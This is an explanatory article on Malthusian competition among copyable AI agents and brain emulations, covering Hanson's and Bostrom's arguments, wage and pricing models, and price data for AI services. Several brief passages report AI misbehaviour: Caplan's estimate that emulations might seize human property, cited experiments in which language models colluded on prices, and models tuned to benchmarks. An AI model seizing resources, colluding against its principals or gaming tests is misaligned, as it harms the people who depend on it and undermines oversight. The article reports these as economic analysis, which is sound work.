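# Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents and the human share of income and resources

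## What is Malthusian competition among AI agents?

Malthusian competition among AI agents is a possible future in which agents multiply until each one earns only enough to cover its running cost, mainly hardware and energy. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps most people poor. Copyable AI agents are software that does work on its own and that someone can duplicate, skills included, for little more than the cost of the hardware each copy runs on. If new copies appear whenever pay exceeds running cost, pay should drift down towards that cost.

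The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known versions of this argument, and both draw conclusions from it about human wages, human wealth and what kinds of activity survive. These conclusions rest on different assumptions, so some could be true while others are false.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, started from the premises that people need food and will go on having children. He used the record of the United States for his figure that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years. He thought food production could grow by at most a fixed amount in each such period. If Britain's seven million people doubled at that rate for a century, there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

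Malthus described a cycle in which the food supply limits the population. It begins when food that used to support seven million people must feed seven and a half or eight million. There are more labourers than jobs, so wages fall, while the price of food rises. Couples put off marriage, families struggle to raise children, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure existing fields, until the food supply catches up. Labourers are then fairly comfortable again, and the cycle repeats.

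The fixed increments of food are the weakest part of this, and the theory can do without them. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reduce it to two features. Higher living standards make the population grow, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before, because land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can expand. In their model output per worker is

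y = (AX/L)^α

where A is technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α lies between 0 and 1. People spend a fraction γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so each person has n = γy/ρ children. The model gives every child a single parent, so the population holds steady when n = 1, which happens when y = ρ/γ.

Technology (A) does not appear in that last expression, so improving it does not make people richer in the long run. If A doubles, income per worker jumps at first, but families then grow and the workforce expands until it has also doubled and income per worker is back at ρ/γ.

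A Malthusian condition is a state in which population grows until average income is only enough to maintain that population. That income can be above human subsistence, the lowest income on which a person can live. In the model, this income depends on ρ, the cost of adding one more person. The less it costs to add a worker, the lower the income at which population growth stops, which is worrying if the workers are software that can be copied at little cost.

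Ashraf and Galor also tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Dense populations may themselves produce more inventions, so they needed a source of technological differences that population had not caused. They used the date at which each region took up farming, which they traced in turn to the number of local wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication. Better technology and more productive land each went with significantly denser populations. Neither had a statistically detectable effect on income per head, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. Income figures for the year 1 are reconstructions, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the difference between the two effects is large.

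Wages returned to their resting point slowly, though. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) traces wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, when plague was frequent, the population halved and real wages rose substantially. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen, and in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. But the paper estimates that a doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, so England needed more than a century to recover half of the population lost to a plague. Because population responded so weakly to income, modest productivity growth could keep wages well above their resting point for generations.

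### How industrial economies escaped

Malthus published just as the pattern was breaking down. According to Ashraf and Galor, world income per head has risen about tenfold over the past two centuries. Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that output in the advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution.

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe the escape from Malthusian conditions in stages. First, technological progress sped up, and population growth absorbed only part of the extra output instead of nearly all of it. More of each year's progress went into income per head after the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that has spread across the world since the late nineteenth century. Galor attributes this fall mainly to rising demand for human capital (education and skill). Land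 also became less important. Bouscasse and colleagues point to steam power, which gave England energy that did not take up fields, and credit this shift away from land with much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution.

Human reproduction also has a maximum speed. A population that doubles every twenty-five years, the rate Malthus took as his rule, grows by about 2.8% a year. If the economy grows faster than that, even such a population gets richer per head. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that once economic growth exceeds the maximum rate at which ordinary humans can have babies, wealth per head has to rise, at least until raw materials or new knowledge run short or somebody builds artificial wombs.

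### What copying changes

Hanson's article is about a kind of worker without that limit. He imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and build a computer model of it that behaves as the person would. He called this model an upload, though the more common term is brain emulation, or "em". An em can be productive in most trades, and its owner or the em itself can copy it. The two minds start with the same memories and professional skills.

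A human lawyer needs about twenty-five years of upbringing and education before starting work, while a copy of an em lawyer needs only a computer to run on. Hanson concluded that the em population could grow "as fast as factories could generate new upload brains and bodies", provided someone paid the factories. He expected lenders to do so because the copies could start repaying them out of wages. The cost of training helped bring down human birth rates, but it doesn't limit the number of agents in the same way, because once someone has trained one agent, each copy costs no more than an untrained agent.

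This is why the poor record of Malthusian predictions since 1800 is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* called the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but accepted that it would work once minds can be copied like software. In England, Malthusian pressure took a century to have half its effect. With copies, the corresponding delay is the time it takes to build and power the machines.

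In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about this scenario, Hanson argues that competition among ems would lower their wages to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs them. According to the passage in Econlib's review, he assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

Hanson's conclusions may not all hold for AI in general. His 1994 article assumes that emulation arrives before anyone can write human-level software from scratch, and he says many of the consequences may no longer apply once such software exists. An em has a human's wants and might refuse to make copies that would lead miserable lives, but an AI agent designed by a company may have no such reluctance. The economics of copying applies to both, but predictions about what the copies want or whom they are loyal to are much less reliable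 for AI agents.

### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom takes up the question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is mostly about the danger that a single AI system gains control of the world, but this chapter is about a multipolar outcome, in which no single agent or body is in control after advanced AI is developed.

The opposite of Malthusian competition is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere would qualify. A singleton may contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global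 coordination problems, and one of Bostrom's examples is preventing evolutionary pathways that end badly. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Hanson is a prominent defender of the opposite view.

*Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter's first part, lists four assumptions that the chapter's economic argument depends on: substitutes for human workers are cheap, they arrive rapidly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. The substitutes must be cheap because an employer will not pay a person much more than the price of a machine that does the same job. Rapid arrival gives people little time to save or to change the law. Under light regulation, nobody caps the number of copies or reserves jobs for humans. Strong property rights let the machines' owners keep what the machines earn, which could be very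 good or very bad for people, depending on who the owners are.

Bostrom therefore expects human labour to earn roughly the price of its substitutes, perhaps less than a human needs to live. Capital, which now includes the AI, earns all the income, which is very large. People who own capital become very rich, and those who own none depend on charity or redistribution. If new digital minds can draw on a common pool, their population then grows until resources limit it. He thinks a society can avoid this if parents have to endow their own offspring.

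### Four claims that can come apart

Discussions of the subject tend to run four claims together:

- AI agents' pay falls to their running cost.
- Human wages fall.
- The human share of wealth and resources shrinks.
- Selection, meaning the spread of those types of agent that gain resources and copies faster than others, removes activity that serves people.

Cheap agents do not by themselves mean low human wages. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple growth model to distinguish two effects. Machines compete with people when they take over new jobs, but they make the remaining human work more valuable when they get better at jobs they already do. In the model, the second effect is stronger at first, so human wages rise with computer productivity. Later the competition can become the stronger effect, and wages fall. Even when machines can do everything, people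 may keep some jobs because some customers have "a basic preference for work done by humans", an exception Bostrom makes in a chapter passage reprinted by Afflictor.

Human wages could also drop to nothing while people keep nearly all the income. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid to people as wages, and it would be zero if AI agents did all the work. But if people owned every data centre, mine and power plant, they would still receive all the income left after running costs. Low AI pay would help people keep those assets, because an agent that earns exactly its running cost has nothing left to buy them with. Agents that earned far more and could legally own property could become the majority owners fairly soon.

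The human share can also shrink while wages and human fortunes both rise, because wealth that humans don't own can grow faster than wealth they do. Hanson expected something close to this in 1994. He advised readers who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", with their descendants holding a declining fraction of total wealth.

Selection also requires that agents differ in their aims, that copies inherit those aims, and that nobody with enough power intervenes to change the result. Hanson thought that, over many generations of copying, selection would eliminate spending on "frills" that did not raise long-term productivity. But a singleton could let agents compete on price in an ordinary labour market, so that their pay fell to running cost, and still tax or forbid the lines of agents that did nothing for people.

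### What "the human share" means

The human share can mean the fraction of income that people receive, the fraction of wealth that they own, or the fraction of resources used on their behalf. These can differ. A person living on a state pension may have income but no wealth, and someone else may own land that earns nothing. A public park serves people without adding to anyone's income or private wealth. Physical resources are the hardest to count. People might own all the power stations on paper while nearly all the electricity ran agents that worked for other agents. Whether that electricity served people would depend on whether the agents' work eventually produced anything useful to people.

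None of these shares measures how well off people are. With invented figures for income, starting from a world in which people receive all of it:

| | Total income | People's income | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copyable agents | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Share falls, people richer | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Share falls, people poorer | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |

In the middle row, people's share of total income falls by nine-tenths, but their income doubles. Many would accept that trade, although a group with a tenth of total income may also lose some of its say over laws and taxes. The outcome in the bottom row is disastrous for anyone who was already near subsistence.

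Even in the middle row, people could end up worse off, because what they can buy with their income depends on prices. Korinek raises the possibility that computers, robots and human labour become cheaper relative to other goods while housing, energy and food become more expensive. If the price of land rose fivefold, people with twice the money could afford less than half as much land as before.

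## Why would cheap copying push AI workers' pay down to their running cost?

Hanson worked through the argument in 1994 with the example of a contract lawyer who is an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would start with only her memories and skills. Hanson first supposes that she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. In that case, she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn as a contract lawyer.

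Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that one of them would find life worth living on $30,000. Her copy could repay the loan for its computer and body out of the $70,000 difference. Later, she and the copy are each offered the same deal to be copied. The extra lawyers have pushed the wage down a little, but both have reason to accept as long as it still covers $30,000 plus the repayments.

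Even if most ems refused such offers, it would make little difference. A lawyer who won't work for less than $60,000 loses her clients to copies of one who will. Hanson concluded that lawyers' pay would quickly fall to near the lowest wage that any single em lawyer accepts. Many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of those working would be copies of the same person. He wrote of "a few such uploads" rather than one because, as a footnote explains, there must be enough of them that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. A lone willing lawyer might limit her copying, because every copy she makes competes with her.

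Hanson expected copying to push wages down more slowly in some trades than in others. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, which limits how fast firms can absorb newcomers. A large family of copies who think alike may do badly at creative work, but standardised workers could have an advantage in contract law, because clients could use one copy's reputation to judge what to expect from another. If no em had yet trained for a trade, one could borrow to learn it, provided the wage covered the loan as well as her minimum.

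### Where the fall stops

Pay could stop falling at one of two limits. Hanson calls the first a limit of values, where almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is a limit of subsistence, where ems would accept a lower wage, but the lower standard of living would make them too unproductive to earn it.

Hanson thought that if ems had typical human values, those values would at first keep pay from falling to subsistence, since few people who would make productive ems would work for so little. He didn't expect this to last, because lenders would look for the few who would, and those few would make the most copies.

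In a list of ten criticisms of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Hanson underrates how strong this filter would be. He asks why employers who can choose a handful of people to copy wouldn't choose humble workaholics with little personal life, who serve without complaint. He concludes that most of the book's detail about em society is roughly the opposite of what would happen. But his objection strengthens the wage argument, because the more docile the copies are, the less likely their values are to keep pay above subsistence.

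In a passage of the book that Econlib reprints, Hanson argues that ems should lose most of the extra pay for being smarter or healthier, because the best workers are as easy to copy as any others. Pay would still vary with the cost of training for each task. Employers who now limit their use of lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

### A formula for the wage

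Hanson later broke the wage into parts. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the period when he was writing the book, he adds together the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Per hour of work, that is

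w = h + F/(N × H) + m

where h is the hourly cost of hardware, F is the cost of training, N is the number of copies, H is the number of hours each copy works and m is the premium that draws in a second competitor.

Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $100 million, the premium is $0.10, and each copy works 5,000 hours. None of these figures is an estimate.

| Copies | Hardware | Training, per hour | Premium | Total per hour |
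|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.00 | $20.00 | $0.10 | $22.10 |
| 10,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $4.10 |
| 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $2.30 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.00 | $0.02 | $0.10 | $2.12 |

When the cost of training is spread over a million copies, it adds two cents an hour, and hardware makes up nearly the whole price. Training makes up nine-tenths of the price if there are only a thousand copies. The formula therefore predicts pay close to running cost in trades that employ huge numbers of similar workers, and much higher pay in small, specialised trades.

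The premium matters because once both competitors have spent the $100 million to train their workers, either can win customers by cutting its price as far as the $2 hardware cost. A sensible investor expects this and stays out unless the expected profit is worth the risk. Ten cents an hour comes to $500 million across a million copies but only $500,000 across a thousand, which is unlikely to tempt anyone to spend $100 million challenging an established rival. The two would also have to share the work, and with 500 copies each, training would cost $40 an hour and the total would be $42.10. Some small trades may therefore have room for only one supplier.

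Hardware cost per hour of work depends on how much of the time a worker is idle. AI agents don't need rest, but an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies a computer for three hours per hour of work. Hanson pointed out that a copy that ends after its eight-hour shift costs a third as much, and he expected most em workers to be such short-lived copies.

For today's AI, most of the running cost is the price of the equipment. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning one. AI workers' pay can therefore fall below their running cost for a while, because the owner of a half-empty data centre gains by renting it out at any price above the operating bill, even if the rent never recovers the $38 billion. This can last only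 until the servers wear out, since nobody will replace them unless the price covers the full running cost.

### Agents that somebody owns

The contract lawyer decides whether to copy herself, and she collects the wage. An AI system today does neither, because a company owns it and charges customers for its work. The system's rental price therefore falls, rather than a wage.

The hardware still costs the same, so the floor on pay doesn't change. A reader of Caplan's post asked why anybody would pay ems (brain emulations) if their owners can copy and delete them at will. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that ems cost money whether or not anyone pays them. He also said that controlling them may be hard, and compared this to the limited control shareholders have over public companies.

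An AI's values don't limit copying unless a developer builds in some reluctance to be copied or the law requires it, so the owner makes another copy whenever the rent it would earn exceeds its cost. In this respect, the argument works better for AI than for emulated human minds (ems).

Hanson's story fits AI models less well when it comes to competition. In the story, any copy of the lawyer can decide to make more copies, so supply grows without anyone planning it. Copies of an AI model can't do this if the owner controls the files. Suppose human lawyers charge $60 an hour and a single company owns the only AI system able to replace them. The company can charge $59 an hour, even though its costs are $2.12 an hour, and keep the difference. So for an owned system, Hanson's conclusion holds only if at least two suppliers compete on price.

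Caplan thinks it odd to call humans marginal in Hanson's scenario if they own the em economy, since nobody would call subsistence farmers marginal if they held 90% of the industrial world's assets. But he also doubts that humans would keep what they own. By Hanson's account, ems live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year is around 40%. This is correct if there are about a hundred em generations in a human year, each with an independent chance of revolt. Caplan himself thinks that ems would be too docile to pose a serious threat.

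### What could hold the price up

A cartel or a single dominant supplier is the most obvious way to keep prices high. Hanson thought that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no single copy could flood the market. An AI company can do the same by refusing to serve more customers. But this only works until another family or company trains for the same trade. The more the cartel charges above cost, the more a newcomer can earn by undercutting it.

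*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform on which language-model agents bid for jobs or skipped a round to train. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut one another, prices fell and stayed low, and the agents trained less. In a comparison of eight models, the model with the largest market share won its jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget. The agents' earnings were the prices they bid, with no running cost deducted, so the experiment demonstrates undercutting but not whether prices would fall to running cost.

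Copying can also weaken competition. In a separate simulation with agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues varied how many jobs one agent could take at once. When agents could take more jobs, a larger share of the work went to those with the best reputations. A single agent could take over the whole market when there was only one type of job, but the work was spread much more evenly with 64 types because agents could specialise. Chiu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which language models colluded on prices, so AI sellers may not always undercut one another.

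Intellectual property can also keep pay above running cost by giving owners a monopoly. Hanson compared training ems to developing software, where a seller charges well above the cost of one more copy to recover a large initial outlay. Without some protection, few would pay for the training. But patents and trade secrets don't stop a rival from training a different system for the same job, and thieves may ignore them. Hanson worried that an em who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. He also expected a few ems to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy, and even one good open-source lawyer would keep other lawyers' fees low.

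A shortage of chips would work differently, by raising the running cost itself. Suppose there are enough computers for a million AI lawyers and customers want ten million. The rent on a computer then rises until customers want only a million. The agents still earn only their running cost, because that cost includes the rent, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. Scarcity can therefore keep AI labour expensive for years without contradicting this part of the Malthusian argument.

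How long a shortage of AI workers lasts depends on how much it costs investors to add more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices of the time, a computer that fast cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, that would be the price of adding one worker. Spread over three years of 5,000 hours each, it comes to $1 an hour before electricity. Investors would have reason to keep building while AI workers earned more than that plus the cost of electricity. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the data centres and chips being built in the current boom could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

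Caplan expects much slower growth than Hanson does. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month, partly on the grounds that a 3D printer can already print about half of its own parts in three days. Caplan replies that there are hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, natural resources and suitable locations, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. His case on speed is stronger, because one machine that copies half of itself is weak evidence of how fast an economy can build power stations and chip factories. But slow construction only delays the fall in the price of AI labour, unless the bottleneck is something nobody can produce more of.

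### Minimum wages and hidden copies

A government could also set a minimum wage. In the io9 interview, Hanson accepts that such laws could raise em pay, but expects places that adopt them to lose business to places that don't. The further the minimum rises above the market wage, the more employers would gain from running copies in secret. Stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

Hanson goes further in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose it costs $10 a year to run an em and the law sets the wage at $100. Anyone with a hidden computer and a stolen copy could then make $90 a year from slave labour. Hanson draws on the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom, in which enslaving a worker is profitable only if free workers earn well above the cost of keeping them alive. By 1300 Europe was crowded and wages were low, and serfdom had faded there. It developed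 in Russia mainly in the sixteenth century, when new land made labour scarce. Hanson concludes that the safest protection against em slavery is to let wages fall to near subsistence, where owning a slave brings little profit.

Enslaving ems could still be profitable. If free ems refuse to work for less than $3 an hour and the hardware costs $2, a slaver gains $1. Coercion could also get more work out of the same computer. The book plays this down, on the grounds that employers today almost never use pain to motivate skilled workers. Caplan answers that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan argues that fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

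If AI agents have no welfare to protect, hiding a copy is more like running an unlicensed still than keeping a slave. But a minimum price, or a tax on each copy, would create the same incentive to cheat. Hanson thought catching cheats could require continually inspecting every object that might contain a computer. That is true of small systems, but a $38 billion data centre is hard to hide.

### What has happened to AI prices

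Hanson argues that competition should hold the price of AI close to its running cost, whatever that cost is. Falling prices alone wouldn't confirm this, because they could come from cheaper computing, thinner supplier margins, or both. Price studies still offer indirect evidence, since a supplier with no rivals would have less reason to pass its savings on.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The method, described in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), is to find the cheapest way of reaching a given score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level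 science, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, more than 700 times cheaper, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. TGRT Haber's *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, puts the decline at 66% per quarter at first and 32% two years later. Even the slower rate makes a capability nearly five times cheaper each year. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI also concedes that companies may tune their models to do well on particular tests without improving as much on real work.

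Customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and the price of a token can move very differently from the price of a finished job. *Token Arena* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI services, calculates the cost of a correct answer as

price per token × tokens used ÷ accuracy

In a hypothetical example, one model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per answer and is right half the time, so each correct answer costs two cents. A second model costs half as much per token but uses 6,000 tokens per answer and is right three-quarters of the time, which brings the cost of a correct answer to four cents.

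*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures token prices from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 listed prices from 86 providers. The listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the estimated decline came in 2025, mostly in the months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and prices did not measurably fall between January and July 2026. This looks more like new competitors entering the market, as Hanson describes, than a price war between existing ones, although several of the important new models were OpenAI's own smaller models.

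A 40% annual fall is far slower than a thirteenfold one, but the two studies measure different things. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, taking into account how many tokens each model uses. Zhu tracks the price per token across all models on sale. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of the models, but it cuts Zhu's estimate of the fall in token prices from 40% to about 29% a year, and the interval then includes no fall.

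Meanwhile, the cost per task has risen for frontier models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models, even as the price of reaching any given score fell quickly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise in cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the models have improved.

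There is little direct evidence on margins. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* interprets the more than tenfold fall in token prices for equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025 as a sign of both greater competition and greater efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that large profits are hard to sustain when any lead over competitors may be brief. But Zhu warns that list prices may be far from cost in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing, and some suppliers may be selling at a loss to win customers. Redwood Research's 3% figure is more informative, because a monopolist selling a perfect substitute for human work would charge nearly what the human costs, and AI companies charge far less. Part of the discount may reflect quality, however, since a worker who fails half the time is worth much less than one who doesn't.

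## What happens to human wages when AI can do the same work?

If AI suppliers compete on price, an equally good human lawyer can charge no more than the $2.12 an hour that an AI lawyer costs in the earlier example.

For the economy as a whole, this ceiling on wages isn't necessarily low. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell responds to people who ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much valuable work, power plant owners will be able to charge a lot for it. Cheap agents that enter a single trade, such as law, lower pay there because customers want only so much legal work. When agents enter every trade at once, customers also have more to spend, so the effect on wages is harder to predict.

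### Agents as extra workers

The simplest model counts AI agents as additional workers. Total output is then

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is capital such as factories and offices, L is the number of human workers, and M is machine labour, measured by the number of people it could replace. Adding M to L assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces. With a common choice for F, this is

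w = (1 − a) A (K/(L + M))^a

where a lies between 0 and 1. The wage therefore depends on technology and on the amount of capital per worker, with agents included among the workers.

Suppose a is one-third and agents make the workforce eight times larger. If capital stays the same, the wage halves. If capital also grows eightfold, the wage doesn't change. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth, which needn't lower wages as long as the new workers get as much equipment as the old ones had. This holds under constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. It fails if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If landowners receive a tenth of all income, for example, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage unless technology improves.

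Capital may not keep up with the number of agents. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett argued that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can replace people in every kind of work, arrived while factories and railways were still scarce, wages could crash. But Barnett also expects agents to speed up construction and research, which would raise K and A, and he thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years.

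Wages also depend on what investors choose to build. Trammell works through a case in which they divide their capital between robots and the equipment that robots and people use. The wage then settles at

w = (ac)^a (1 − a)^(1 − a)

where c is the amount of capital it takes to make one robot that can do a person's work. With a at one-third again, robots that need only an eighth as much capital mean a wage half as high. Investors put more of their money into robots when robots are cheap, which leaves less equipment for each worker. So even when nothing is in fixed supply, wages can fall if AI agents become cheaper much faster than other equipment does.

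### When some work still needs people

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the period before AI can do everything. It divides work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks, and people must do whatever is left. The tasks complement one another, so extra slides are of little use without somebody to teach the class.

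In this model, automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. If the amount of capital doesn't change, wages rise at first and then fall. In one of the paper's illustrations there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour. Total wages grow until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. Labour stops being scarce when

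K/L = Φ/(1 − Φ)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%. People are still necessary for the other 9% of tasks, but there are so many workers for so few tasks that a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

More capital raises this threshold, so wages depend on whether saving and investment keep up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, and wages grow by about 2% a year. With the paper's parameters, faster automation raises wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because investment can't keep up, and above 18% wages collapse. These figures depend heavily on the assumed return on capital, so they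 aren't forecasts.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever only if there is always enough difficult work left, meaning that the distribution of task complexity has a thick tail. But the brain's computing power is finite, so the complexity of human tasks may have a limit. If it does, machines can eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save. Wages grow slightly before the collapse if full automation takes twenty years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

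How far wages fall depends mostly on the model's assumptions. With the paper's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, partly because one unit of capital in the model can replace one worker in every task that machines can do. If it took a hundred units of capital to replace a worker, the final wage would be much higher. Trammell similarly objects that Korinek and Suh's estimate of the final wage depends on which parameter they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes, and that a different choice could produce any final wage. By his account, Korinek agreed that they had no particular justification for their choice.

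### When computing power is the scarce input

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion than a collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any given time but keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. If all work is of this kind, total output is

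Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of computing. A person earns the value of the computing that their work saves. If a unit of computing is worth $2 and it would take 50 units to replace an hour of a therapist's work, the therapist earns $100 an hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than this limit, since otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs.

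The therapist still earns $100 when the economy has a thousand times as much computing power, but total output has grown enormously, so the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28, so wages would then be less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total income. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that each unit of computing produces more every year. By his formula, wages would then rise too, though more slowly than output.

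Restrepo argues that AGI can't make total wages lower than they were before it. If it did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Workers would keep leaving for the zone until wages elsewhere rose to match.

This claim is about total wages, and some workers could still lose a great deal. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is working out how to automate a job, the pay of radiologists, for example, drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do. If computing power is the obstacle, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout.

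A bigger problem is that people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo concedes in both the July 2025 draft and the later version that the argument fails if people and AI need the same finite resource, but adds in the later version that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Equipment poses a similar problem. In Restrepo's model, the economy before AGI runs on human skill, without machines or buildings. Real workers would need tractors and workshops in their zone, and this equipment would be expensive if robots offered investors a better return. Trammell's formula includes this competition between robots and equipment, and wages can fall in his model.

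### When land or energy is scarce

Barnett's argument that wages could fall below human subsistence depends on some inputs, such as land and energy, being in fixed supply. As long as technology improves quickly, it can make up for a shortage of these inputs. He argues that this can't last forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional agent leaves less land and energy for everyone else, and wages fall as they do in Malthus's theory.

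In a Malthusian economy, population growth pushes wages down to human subsistence, where hunger stops the population from growing further. Food doesn't limit the number of AI agents, so they can keep multiplying until pay falls to the cost of running them, which could be much less than a person needs to live.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, as he says, and the argument from physical limits gives them little support, because it proves only that growth must eventually slow, which could be thousands of years away. A wage crash within 20 years is more likely to come from AI agents multiplying faster than factories and power stations.

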